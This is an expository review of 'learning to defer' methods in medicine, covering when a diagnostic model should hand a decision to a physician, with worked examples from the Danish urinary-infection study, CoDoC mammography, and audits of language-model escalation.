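If a model estimates a 55% risk of a clot for a patient with an ordinary record, and physicians are right about 52% of such patients, the model should decide, because deferring 100 of them would add three errors. An atypical patient might have a rare combination of active cancer and a previous clot. If the model estimates an 80% risk for this patient, and physicians are right about 90% of patients with the same record, the model should defer unless asking the physician is counted as more than a tenth of an error. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 does the opposite in both cases, abstaining at 55% and predicting at 80%.

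This comparison partly accounts for information that only the physician has. Physicians might be right 90% of the time because they ask about recent operations, and the rule can use that accuracy rate without any data on operations. But a fact missing from a patient's record still can't affect whether the rule assigns that patient to the model or the physician. Mozannar and Sontag describe the hard part of the task as identifying when to defer without access to the expert's extra information.

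### Training the classifier and the rejector

A system of this kind has two parts, a classifier that predicts the outcome and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the physician makes the prediction. Training them requires each past patient's record, the true outcome and a physician's answer. The true outcome and the physician's answer have to be separate. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pneumonia on chest X-rays, where the truth could come from the consensus of three or more radiologists and the answer from a single radiologist outside that group. Such data are expensive to collect. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision-makers, which is cheaper, but the rejector then learns how well a typical physician does, and its estimate may be wrong for the one on duty.

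The most obvious method is to train a classifier, train another model to predict when the physician will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can make poor use of the classifier. In their example, physicians classify the larger of two groups perfectly, while a classifier limited to a straight boundary can't separate the sick from the healthy in that group. A classifier trained on everyone has to fit both groups with one boundary and does badly in both. If it is trained together with the rejector, the model that decides which patients go to the physicians, the larger group can go to the physicians and the classifier can fit only the smaller one.

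Their own method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the network produces three numbers that add up to 1: *q*(yes), *q*(no) and *q*(defer). The penalty for each training patient is

−log *q*(true outcome) − *m* log *q*(defer),

where *m* is 1 if the physician was right and 0 otherwise. The network thus learns to raise *q*(defer) on the kinds of patient whom physicians judge correctly. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the three numbers become *p*/(1 + *a*), (1 − *p*)/(1 + *a*) and *a*/(1 + *a*), and the system follows the largest. For the patient at 55%, they are 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34, so the system predicts a clot. For the atypical patient at 80%, they are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so it defers.

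Learning when to defer can be hard with finite data and models of limited flexibility. Mozannar and colleagues built a simple test problem that a linear classifier and a linear rejector, which decides when to defer, could solve together without error. Every earlier training method they tried failed to find a good pair. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, even when a perfect pair exists. They developed an exact method for moderately sized datasets and a new penalty function that solved their test problem.

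A shortage of physicians' answers is harder to remedy. Suppose a hospital has recorded a physician's answer for ten patients with both active cancer and a previous clot, and nine of the answers were right. The observed accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%, so the hospital can't tell whether physicians are more accurate than a model that is right 80% of the time. With 90 right answers out of 100, the range would narrow to between 82% and 95%, but in a population like that of the thrombosis study, finding 100 such patients would take about 18,000 records. With few answers for atypical patients, a rejector extrapolates from patients with more common records, as the risk model does, so its choice between the model and the physician is least reliable for atypical patients.

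### Two thresholds and unequal harms

Madras and his co-authors use a simpler design that needs no new classifier. They put two thresholds on an existing model's risk estimates. The hospital treats patients above the upper threshold and withholds treatment from those below the lower one. Physicians decide about everyone in between.

The best thresholds depend on the harms of each error and on how well physicians do. With *B* and *H* again the benefit of needed treatment and the harm of needless treatment, suppose that, left to decide alone, physicians treat a proportion *s* of patients with the disease and a proportion *f* of those without it, and that asking them costs *k* per patient. The expected gain from deferring is

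*psB* − (1 − *p*)*fH* − *k*.

Withholding treatment gains nothing, so deferring is better than withholding when *p* is above

(*fH* + *k*) / (*sB* + *fH*).

Treating everyone gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, so deferring is better than treating when *p* is below

((1 − *f*)*H* − *k*) / ((1 − *s*)*B* + (1 − *f*)*H*).

The table gives the resulting range for several combinations, with *H* always 1.

| Benefit of needed treatment (*B*) | Physicians treat, with / without the disease | Cost of asking (*k*) | Defer between |
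|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% / 20% | 0 | 20% and 80% |
| 9 | 80% / 20% | 0 | 3% and 31% |
| 9 | 80% / 20% | 0.3 | 7% and 19% |
| 9 | 60% / 40% | 0 | 7% and 14% |

When the two errors are equally bad, the range is the same as under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2. When missing an infection is nine times as bad as treating needlessly, both thresholds fall and the range no longer includes 50%.

Deferring outside the range does harm and takes up time. At a 50% risk with *B* = 9, treating everyone has an expected gain of 4.0 per patient. Physicians deciding alone would achieve only 3.5, because they would leave a fifth of the infections untreated. A rule that counted all errors equally would still defer, because physicians would be correct for 80% of these patients and any guess from the estimate alone would be correct for 50%. At an 11% risk, the same rule would let the model decide, because guessing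 that nobody is infected is correct for 89% of patients. Yet deferring these patients would raise the expected gain from 0.1 to 0.6. Learning to defer can avoid both mistakes if developers train the system on harms instead of error counts, which Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows.

The physicians in the last row of the table are not much better than chance. If a hospital with such physicians believed they were as good as those in the second row, it would defer to them on every patient with a risk between 3% and 31%. For a patient with a 25% risk, treatment has an expected gain of 1.5, while the physicians' decisions have an expected gain of about 1.05, so deferral would make such patients worse off. If physicians treated infected and uninfected patients equally often, both deferral thresholds would equal the treatment threshold of 10%, and no patient would be worth deferring.

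A rule with two thresholds treats patients with the same estimated risk alike, so an ordinary patient and an atypical one, both at 80%, get the same decision even if physicians are much better with one of them. Madras and his co-authors also describe a version in which deferral depends on the whole record, but it again requires physicians' answers on rare patients.

### When physicians have limited time

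A hospital may have more patients who would benefit from a physician's decision than its physicians can see. Mozannar and colleagues represent this limit as a cap on the share of cases the system may defer. The hospital should then rank patients by how much they would gain from deferral and defer them in that order until the physicians' time runs out.

Suppose a physician has time for only one of three patients. Deferring the patient with an estimated risk of 55% would lower the chance of a correct decision by 3 percentage points, and deferring the atypical patient at 80% would raise it by 10. The third patient has an estimated risk of 65%, and physicians are right for 70% of such patients, so deferral would raise the chance by 5 points. The atypical patient should go first. If the hospital ranked patients by how close their estimated risks were to 50%, the physician would see the patient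 at 55%, for whom deferral makes a correct decision less likely.

In the two-threshold rule, scarce physician time acts like a higher *k*, the penalty for asking the physician. Raising *k* from 0 to 0.3 in the table narrows the range of risks deferred to the physician from 3–31% to 7–19%, leaving the patients nearest the treatment threshold. Above about 0.54, the rule defers no one. A cap on the average share of deferred cases doesn't prevent a queue on a busy night, when more patients may fall in the range than physicians can see. To avoid one, a hospital would have to narrow the range as the department filled up.

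### An early comparison of uncertainty and learned deferral

In 2021, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* compared three ways to choose which patients to defer. The researchers trained 50 neural networks for each diagnosis. The first method deferred patients when the networks' diagnoses differed. The second used a network with "defer" as an extra answer. The third also used a network with that extra answer, but gave it the 50 estimates and measures of how much they differed. The F1 scores below exclude deferred patients.

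| Diagnosis | F1 without deferral | F1 with deferral | Deferred by learned rule | Deferred by learned rule with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge notes | 0.74 | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any other chronic illness, from insurance records | 0.70 | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | – | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |

Deferring on disagreement alone did nearly as well as the combined method for heart attacks. It hardly helped for chronic illness, because all 50 networks gave the same diagnosis for 86% of patients, and many of those diagnoses were wrong. Disagreement alone could therefore defer at most 14% of patients, which raised F1 only to 0.73. The combined method could still find some of the errors on which the networks agreed, by learning which patterns of estimates tended to accompany errors.

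The experiment included no physicians. The researchers gave every deferral the same penalty and, when they calculated results for all patients, assumed that every deferred patient received the correct diagnosis. The learned rules were therefore closer to Chow's rule than to full learning to defer, since they could not identify patients on whom a physician would do worse than the model. For each condition, the researchers also discarded many patients who did not have it, to make the two groups similar in size. Deferral rates could be quite different in a hospital where the condition is rarer.

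### Physicians whose accuracy changes during the day

All these rules treat a physician's accuracy with a given kind of patient as fixed, but it can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the model has an 80% chance of being right about the atypical patient, and physicians are right about 90% of similar patients when they start work but only 78% several hours later, the model should defer early in the shift and decide the case itself later on.

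Mou and colleagues therefore let the physician's accuracy in the deferral rule vary with time. In one version, the system has a separate "defer" output for each point in a working day. In another, a network that carries information from case to case also uses the physician's recent record of right and wrong answers. The system gets feedback on the physician's answers only for deferred cases that someone later checks.

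They tested both versions on 224,316 chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed the pattern in a study of tired trainees. It fell over each day and partly recovered after the midday break, with less recovery towards the end of the week. A standard deferral system, trained separately for each weekday, had an average AUC of 0.792 over 14 findings. Accounting for the time of day raised it to 0.837. With a second pattern, based on emergency-department work, the AUC rose from 0.774 to 0.807.

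No clinician took part, and the improvement may be smaller with real radiologists because the researchers exaggerated the decline in the simulated radiologist's accuracy so that they could tell the methods apart. That accuracy also depended only on the time, whereas fatigue may matter more for difficult images.

The system may get most of the benefit without tracking individual answers. In a separate test using accuracy patterns from real people labelling everyday photographs, accounting for time raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, and withholding all feedback about their answers lowered it by at most 0.4 points. Feedback was more useful when someone's accuracy fell unexpectedly. But a system that has stopped deferring to a tired physician gets no more answers from that physician, so it can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check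 for one. They also warn that hospitals could misuse records of physicians' errors to monitor staff, and that giving the model more cases when physicians are tired reduces human oversight when the model is wrong.

### Language models that state their own uncertainty

Language models pose a further problem for these rules because they usually state their confidence as part of the text of their answer. In *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026) present BODHI, a set of instructions meant to make a language model acknowledge uncertainty and ask for missing information, without retraining. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*, the model first classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, drafts one or two questions and notes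 any warning signs, then writes its reply to the clinician. The reply depends on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case, according to the research group's own page, Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*. The model answers directly when the case is routine and its confidence is high, and explicitly recommends involving a human expert when the case is complex and its confidence is low.

BODHI's rule is closer to Chow's than to learning to defer, because it ignores whether the expert would do better. It also depends on the model's estimate of its own confidence, which may be wrong.

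Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, using two small OpenAI models. The share of replies with suitable clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall quality scores rose from 2.5% to 19.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 2.2% for GPT-4o-mini, but communication scores fell by about 12 points for both. OpenAI reports that o3, a larger model, scores 31.6% on HealthBench Hard without BODHI. The sets of cases were not identical, but the choice of model may well matter more than the instructions.

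A model that asks questions in 97% of replies gives a physician little help in deciding which patients need attention. The questions may all be reasonable, since the cases were chosen for their difficulty, but a deferral rule has to separate the cases that need a physician from those that don't. The main results show that the instructions changed how the models replied, but not that the models escalated the cases in which a physician would have decided better. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* reports that the team is working to introduce the framework to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital system in Massachusetts.

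*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models escalate medical cases to a human when they should. The researchers wrote 40 medical scenarios and turned them into 400 short episodes, some with a missing fact, an outdated summary, contradictory sources or a warning sign that arrived late. In each episode, a model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. The researchers told the models to check for all these problems and warned them that missing a necessary escalation was worse than escalating needlessly. The five models still missed between 32% and 97% of the necessary escalations in the test episodes. When escalation was necessary, one model asked for clarification 70% of the time and escalated only 10% of the time.

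The models' stated confidence was of little use for deciding when to escalate. It averaged between 83% and 95% and was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. Its AUC for identifying wrong decisions ranged from 0.48, no better than chance, to 0.77. The best rule Zheng and colleagues found using confidence alone left every decision unchanged. *CLEAR* (2026), which tested medical language models on multiple-choice questions, likewise concludes that changing the instructions does not easily fix the models' lack of humility.

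These models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the largest missed the fewest escalations, so today's strongest models would probably miss fewer. One researcher, not a panel of clinicians, decided which episodes needed escalation. Even so, the largest model made acceptable decisions in 97% of episodes with complete and consistent information but only 78% of those with contradictory sources, so a hospital that tested it only on the first kind would overestimate how well it performs.

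Zheng and colleagues then added a two-threshold rule outside the language model. It calculates a score,

*R* = *w*₁(1 − confidence) + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*M* + *w*₄*D*,

where *C*, *M* and *D* are 1 if the text contains phrases that suggest a contradiction, missing information or danger, and 0 otherwise. The software escalates the case if *R* is above the upper threshold. If *R* is between the two thresholds and the model was going to answer, the software makes it ask for clarification instead. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds on separate episodes, counting a missed escalation as five times as costly as a needless one. (Because correct decisions also earned a point each, the effective ratio was three to one, which means escalating when the chance that it is necessary exceeds 25%.)

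The rule reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but led to needless escalation in 7% to 17% of the other episodes. Leaving out the model's stated confidence made the results no worse. The benefit came from matching phrases, but when the researchers reworded 30 of the phrases, the software detected none of them. It also raised a false alarm for a numb arm after finding the letters "arm" and "numb" in "pharmacy, lot number".

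Uncertainty can also disappear from a patient's record before any such rule is applied. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that when language models rewrite clinical text, their most common error with uncertain diagnoses is to remove the words that express doubt, so "possible pneumonia" may become "pneumonia". The models could often recognise the doubt if asked directly, and instructions to preserve it helped but did not solve the problem. If a hospital used the rewritten text to decide which cases to defer, a patient whose physician was unsure could appear to have a settled diagnosis.

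## Deferral rules tested on physicians' recorded decisions

Researchers can estimate what a deferral rule would have achieved by applying it to old records. They use the physician's recorded decision where the rule defers and the model's decision everywhere else. To score the result, they need to know the true diagnosis of every patient, including those who went untreated. Suspected urinary infections are well suited to this method because a laboratory can check a urine sample for bacteria whatever the physician decides in the meantime.

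### Urinary infections in Danish general practice

A general practitioner who suspects a urinary infection can prescribe an antibiotic at once or wait for the laboratory result. In *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, Ribers and Ullrich (2023) studied this choice in the Danish capital region, where results took 3.1 days on average. They linked records from two hospital laboratories to national registers. They excluded pregnant women and anyone who had received an antibiotic or a laboratory test in the previous four weeks, so that only first consultations remained.

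The main analysis covers 48,406 consultations from 2011 and 2012. Laboratories found bacteria in 39% of the samples. Physicians prescribed immediately in 39% of the consultations, treating 61% of the infected patients and 25% of the uninfected ones. Ribers and Ullrich call a prescription to an uninfected patient overprescribing.

Their model, which combines many small decision trees, used 1,557 variables, including age, sex, past prescriptions, earlier laboratory results, education, income and the medical history of household members. It had no information about the patient's symptoms or tests done in the clinic. The researchers retrained it every month on all earlier consultations and used it to predict the next month's results. Its AUC was 0.72, and its estimates closely matched the observed infection rates.

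### Why physicians did better in the middle

Under the deferral rule, patients with a predicted risk of 32% or less wait for the laboratory result, those at 60.1% or more get an antibiotic at once, and physicians decide for everyone in between. The published totals are enough to estimate what physicians had done in each range.

| Predicted risk | Share of patients | Infected | Infected among those physicians treated at once | Infected among those physicians left waiting |
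|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32% | 35% | 20% | 41% | 12% |
| 32% to 60% | 53% | 44% | 63% | 29% |
| 60% or more | 12% | 72% | 80% | 63% |

Physicians had useful information in all three ranges, since the patients they treated were more likely to be infected than those they left waiting. In the middle range, this information was enough to move a patient's estimated risk across 50%. In the low range, it raised the estimated risk for treated patients from 20% to only 41%, so most of them were uninfected. In the high range, most of the patients left waiting were infected.

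If both kinds of error count equally, physicians made the wrong choice for 24% of low-risk patients, while making everyone wait would have been wrong for 20%. In the high range, physicians were wrong for 41%, while giving everyone an antibiotic would have been wrong for 28%. In the middle range, physicians were wrong for 33%, while making everyone wait would have been wrong for 44%. Physicians were about as good at telling infected from uninfected patients in the low range as in the middle, so they did better than the model in the middle mainly because its estimate there leaves so much uncertainty about who is infected.

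Ribers and Ullrich measure the physicians' advantage differently. Let *y* be 1 if the patient is infected and 0 otherwise, *m* the predicted risk, and *d* 1 if the physician prescribed and 0 otherwise. The advantage is

|*y* − *m*| − |*y* − *d*|.

For an infected patient with a predicted risk of 40%, the measure is 0.6 if the physician prescribed and −0.4 if not. It averaged 0.12 over all consultations. It was positive at intermediate predicted risks and negative at low and high ones.

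This measure somewhat favors physicians because it compares a probability with a yes-or-no decision. In a group with a 25% risk, the model's average error is 0.375. A physician with no extra information who treated nobody would have an average error of 0.25, an apparent advantage of 0.125. At a 50% risk, the same physician would have no advantage, so positive values there are better evidence of private information.

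Some of that information probably came from dipsticks, paper strips that change colour when urine contains signs of infection. Physicians used them in 72% of consultations, most often when the predicted risk was intermediate. They immediately treated 65% of infected patients when they used a dipstick and 48% when they did not. The physicians' advantage was about 0.03 higher with a dipstick. But uninfected patients received more needless prescriptions when physicians used a dipstick, presumably because of false positives. Physicians chose whom to test, so the dipstick may not explain all of these differences.

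In this setting, risk estimates near 50% are largely the same ones that fall near the threshold for prescribing. Patients who wait can still get an antibiotic about three days later, so prescribing at once has less benefit than it would if the alternative were no treatment. A rule that didn't involve physicians but immediately treated as many infections as they did would start prescribing at a risk of 40.5%. The results therefore can't show whether physicians are better at cases with estimates near 50% or at cases near the threshold. Ribers and Ullrich also didn't report separate results for patients whose data were rare.

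### What the rule would have changed

Ribers and Ullrich searched for the pair of thresholds that minimised prescriptions while immediately treating as many infected patients as physicians had. They chose this goal to avoid deciding how much a faster cure is worth compared with the antibiotic resistance that each prescription encourages. A rule that reduces prescriptions without immediately treating fewer infected patients is an improvement however one weighs the two.

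With thresholds of 0.320 and 0.601, physicians kept 52.8% of the decisions. Antibiotic use at the first consultation fell by 8.1% (95% interval 7.4 to 8.9) and overprescribing by 20.3% (18.9 to 21.9). The journal version, *Complementarities between Algorithmic and Human Decision-making* (2024), also reports the 20.3% figure in its abstract.

When the model decided every case using the single threshold of 40.5%, it reversed 39.7% of the physicians' decisions, and antibiotic use rose by 7.1% and overprescribing by 17.9%. How cases were divided between the model and physicians mattered more than the choice of model. A simpler model, a form of logistic regression, gave similar results, cutting antibiotic use by 7.0% when physicians decided 62% of cases and raising it by 11.3% when they decided none.

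The combined rule immediately treats as many infected patients as physicians did, but they are not all the same patients. It reverses 15% of physicians' decisions, or about 7,260. In the high range, it gives an immediate antibiotic to 1,820 infected patients and about 1,050 uninfected patients whom physicians had left waiting. In the low range, it withholds an immediate antibiotic from another 1,820 infected patients and about 2,570 uninfected patients whom physicians had treated. Overall, it results in about 1,520 fewer immediate prescriptions.

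Other thresholds would change the balance between reducing antibiotic use and treating infections immediately. The best rule that kept antibiotic use constant would immediately treat 7.0% more infections. Cutting antibiotic use by 20% would reduce the number of infected patients who immediately got an antibiotic by 10.8%.

Physicians may have had good reasons for not treating some of the 1,820 high-risk infected patients straight away, since bacteria in the urine don't always need treatment and some infections clear up without it. Once the laboratory result arrived, physicians prescribed an antibiotic for 71.8% of these patients. Ribers and Ullrich find this reassuring because an earlier trial suggests about 24% of such infections resolve on their own. But following the rule would still have meant prescribing antibiotics to several hundred patients who managed without them.

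Follow-up prescriptions could also make the overall reduction in antibiotic use smaller. If every infected patient whose treatment the rule delayed later received an antibiotic, total use would fall by 5.3% instead of 8.1%.

Physicians might also have waited because they suspected resistant bacteria and wanted to know which drug would work. The usual first choice in Denmark is mecillinam. Among high-risk patients infected with *E. coli*, the most common cause, 5.8% of those left waiting had mecillinam-resistant bacteria, compared with 3.6% of those treated at once. The difference suggests that physicians had some sense of who had resistant bacteria, but it is too small to explain most of the waiting.

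### Untested patients, compliance and changing thresholds

The study includes only patients whose physicians sent a urine sample to a laboratory. Physicians treat many suspected infections without a laboratory test, and nobody knows how many of those patients were infected. Ribers and Ullrich checked whether the model's estimates looked plausible outside the study. Among patients who received an antibiotic for a urinary infection without a laboratory test, 15.2% had a predicted risk below the lower threshold, close to the 17.7% among infected patients in the study. The estimated reduction in prescriptions was also similar in clinics that tested often and those that tested rarely. These checks are encouraging, but they can't show how many prescriptions the rule would prevent among untested patients.

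The calculation also assumes that physicians comply whenever the rule takes a decision away from them. Some Danish evidence suggests that they wouldn't if the estimate were only advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish general practitioners to assess fictional patients with urinary symptoms. After giving an initial judgement, each physician saw a result from either a dipstick or an AI tool. The two were equally accurate, and the researchers told the physicians how accurate they were. Physicians revised their estimates 41% less in response to the AI tool than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI tool's result.

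The physicians particularly underused negative results, which were more informative than positive ones from both the dipstick and the AI tool. The researchers cite estimates that the relevant part of a dipstick is positive in 81% of infected patients and negative in 58% of uninfected patients, so a positive result raises a 50% risk to 66% and a negative one lowers it to 25%. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI tool, so they prescribed more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. This matters for the deferral rule because about 60% of its reversals withhold an antibiotic that a physician had prescribed. Physicians free to ignore the rule might undo much of its reduction in prescribing, although their decisions on fictional cases may not predict how they would treat real patients.

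Ribers and Ullrich chose the main thresholds after seeing the outcomes for the same two years, which a clinic could not do. When they applied the best thresholds for 2011 to patients from 2012, antibiotic use fell by only 5.0%, compared with 8.6% for thresholds fitted to 2012. The 2011 thresholds also increased the number of infections treated immediately by 3.0%, so they struck a different balance between antibiotic use and early treatment and were not necessarily less efficient. The table shows the 2012 results with thresholds set from the preceding period.

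| How often thresholds change | Antibiotic use | Infections treated at once |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | −5.0% | +3.0% |
| Every six months | −7.9% | 0.0% |
| Quarterly | −8.7% | −0.4% |
| Monthly | −9.2% | −1.0% |

A health service could update the thresholds twice a year and get close to the intended result, but only if it kept sending enough samples to the laboratory. It would also need to keep recording what physicians decide in cases outside the middle range. If the rule made all of those decisions, nobody could tell whether physicians had become better at them.

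A single pair of thresholds also treats all physicians alike. In a companion study, *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (2023), Ribers and Ullrich found that general practitioners differ in how well they diagnose urinary infections and in how they weigh the harms and benefits of prescribing.

### Choosing an antibiotic

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) examines the choice of antibiotics for urinary infections. A laboratory had tested the bacteria from each infection against several drugs, so the researchers knew which drugs would have worked for each patient, including those the physician didn't choose. Broad-spectrum drugs, which act against many kinds of bacteria, are more likely to work, but overusing them promotes resistance.

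One of their methods gives each drug a score,

*r* = *ωY* + (1 − *ω*)(1 − *C*),

where *Y* is 1 if the drug works, *C* is 1 if it is broad-spectrum, and *ω* is the weight on effectiveness. Before the laboratory result arrives, the predicted probability that the drug will work takes the place of *Y*. Suppose *ω* is 0.8 and a broad-spectrum drug has a 95% chance of working, for a score of 0.76. A narrow-spectrum drug with an 80% chance scores 0.84, so it is the better choice. It remains better as long as its chance of working is above 70%.

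Boominathan and colleagues report that their methods chose drugs that were more often effective and less often broad-spectrum than those the clinicians chose. They also trained a version that selects a drug without first predicting whether each one will work, and can leave some cases to physicians. This version defers simple cases, on which physicians typically do well, whereas the Danish rule defers the cases in which the model is least certain.

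Both approaches can make sense. If the physician would probably choose the right drug anyway, deferring does little harm and avoids unnecessary interference, and the model intervenes only where it is likely to improve on the physician's decision. But physicians can also make mistakes when the model's prediction is clear. In Denmark, they made many avoidable errors with patients whose predicted risk was very low or very high, so the rule intervened in those cases.

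The results for drug choice can't show whether some patients could have gone without an antibiotic. In *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (2020), an algorithm reduced the use of second-line antibiotics by 67% relative to clinicians among 3,629 test patients. But Ribers and Ullrich point out that the study included only patients with bacteria in their urine who had received an antibiotic. The later algorithm by Howard and colleagues has the same limitation.

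### Reading medical images with CoDoC

Diagnosing from images differs from deciding about a patient in the clinic because the radiologist and the model work from the same image. Any advantage the radiologist has comes mostly from interpreting it differently.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed CoDoC, a system that decides when to accept a diagnostic model's reading and when to defer to clinicians. Hospitals often can't modify a commercial model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and uses only the score it gives each image. To train CoDoC, developers need the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past patient.

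CoDoC uses these records to estimate how clinicians perform at each level of the model's score. Suppose the records include 200 women with breast cancer and 10,000 without. Of these, 10 women with cancer and 400 without score just above the threshold at which the model recalls women for further tests, so it would recall all 410. Clinicians recalled eight of the 10 with cancer and cleared 350 of the 400 without. Deferring to clinicians on these women would lower sensitivity by 1 percentage point (2 out of 200) and raise specificity by 3.5 points (350 out of 10,000). Deferral is worthwhile unless a point of sensitivity is worth more than 3.5 points of specificity.

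When the records contain few cancers, such counts can change abruptly from one score to the next, and many deferral ranges may fit the records equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates by drawing on data from nearby scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but it improved results at an American hospital where developers had only 26 cancers for tuning.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. The table compares this double-reading process with the model alone and with CoDoC. Two of the CoDoC settings defer to the full double-reading process and one defers to a single reader.

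| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with a single reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The fourth row shows the clearest improvement, with both measures slightly better than under double reading. Recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and readings per mammogram fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The reduction in false positives was 25% according to the abstract, but about 20% when calculated from the rounded specificities.

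The study's statistical test can obscure trade-offs in the other settings. Dvijotham and colleagues counted a result as no worse than the comparison if it was within 5 percentage points. In a population where about 16 women in 1,000 have cancer, a 5-point fall in specificity would mean about 49 more false alarms per 1,000 women. For every 2,000 women, the setting tuned for sensitivity would find about one more cancer than double reading and cause about 20 more false alarms. Deferral to a single reader would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers than double reading, although the researchers describe it as more accurate.

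At the American hospital with few cancers for tuning, CoDoC and the radiologists both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, but CoDoC had a higher specificity (90.9% compared with 84.5%). The test data contained only about 30 cancers, so that sensitivity means missing one.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems for spotting possible tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but did not improve the two strongest. The researchers then fitted a much more flexible rule directly to the test patients, which should give an unrealistically good result, but it still hardly improved on those two systems. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to read deferred cases.

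CoDoC can adapt to a population unlike the model's training data if it has local outcomes to learn from. The mammography model was trained on British and American images, but its accuracy fell when the researchers applied it to a new American population. After they tuned CoDoC on local cases, it sent more than half of the mammograms to radiologists and did better than either the model or the radiologists alone. But like other rules that use only the model's score, CoDoC can't identify a highly unusual mammogram if the model scores it confidently.

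### Deferring and showing the model's advice

A deferral rule can also determine whether the physician sees the model's prediction. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, gave their system three options for each possible finding on a chest X-ray: accept the model's prediction, defer to a radiologist, or defer and show the radiologist the prediction. Seeing the prediction can help radiologists with some findings and mislead them about others, so the best option may vary by finding.

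Their main dataset contains 324 X-rays, which up to ten radiologists read with and without the model's advice. Because different radiologists read different images, the researchers combined their answers into one artificial reader. Across 14 findings, the model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the combined radiologists 91.9%, and the combined radiologists with advice 92.3%. A system that could choose among all three options was right 97.5% of the time and deferred 38.2% of decisions. Ordinary deferral, without the option of showing advice, was no better than the model alone.

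The system did just as well when its only input was which finding to assess. It could have learned, for example, to send every question about an enlarged heart to a radiologist with advice, whoever the patient was. If it deferred about 38% of decisions this way, a radiologist would assess about five of the 14 findings on every X-ray. The radiologist would still have to open every image, so the time saved would be much smaller than the deferral rate suggests. Such a rule also cannot identify atypical patients.

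The comparison with ordinary deferral is puzzling. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinary system learned accidental patterns because the dataset was small, but a rule that makes one choice for each of 14 findings has little capacity to do that. When they repeated the test on two larger datasets, the third option again raised accuracy, from 95.0% to 98.8% in one and from 95.3% to 96.9% in the other. But in both, they simulated the model's answers and the effect of its advice on radiologists. A larger study in which individual radiologists read the same images with and without advice would be more convincing.

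### Which patients the rules defer

A rule that improves the average result can still move treatment from one group of patients to another. Under the main Danish thresholds, men lost far more early treatment than women, and immigrants lost far more than other patients.

| Patients | Left to physicians | Infections treated at once | Antibiotic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 63.5% | +5.0% | +0.6% |
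| Men | 18.1% | −33.1% | −51.9% |
| Under 48 | 51.4% | −19.9% | −28.7% |
| 48 and over | 54.2% | +15.2% | +10.7% |
| Immigrants | 32.8% | −33.7% | −46.9% |
| Non-immigrants | 56.7% | +4.4% | −1.5% |

Differences in infection rates probably explain much of this. Bacteria were present in 24% of the men's samples and 44% of the women's, so an infected man was more likely than an infected woman to have a predicted risk below 32% and have to wait. The model may have estimated his risk correctly from the data it had, but he would still wait three days for an antibiotic that his physician might have prescribed at once after hearing his symptoms.

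Ribers and Ullrich therefore set separate thresholds for each group so that neither lost early treatment. Physicians decided for men with risks between 20.7% and 52.0% and for women with risks between 32.6% and 65.0%. Overall antibiotic use fell by 7.9%, slightly less than the original 8.1%. The reduction shrank to 6.1% when the thresholds protected both age groups, and to 7.0% when they protected both immigrants and non-immigrants. Dividing patients by income did not change the overall reduction.

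Separate thresholds mean that patients with the same predicted risk can get different treatment. At 30%, a man's physician would decide, while a woman would wait for the laboratory result. At 55%, the man would get an antibiotic immediately and the woman's physician would decide. The fairness of this depends partly on whether a delay harms both equally, which the study did not measure. The researchers also protected only one characteristic at a time, so thresholds that are fair to men and women might still disadvantage immigrants.

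The separate thresholds preserve the number of infections that physicians treated in each group. Physicians had immediately treated 55% of infected men and 62% of infected women. If some of that difference was due to worse care for men, the thresholds would preserve it.

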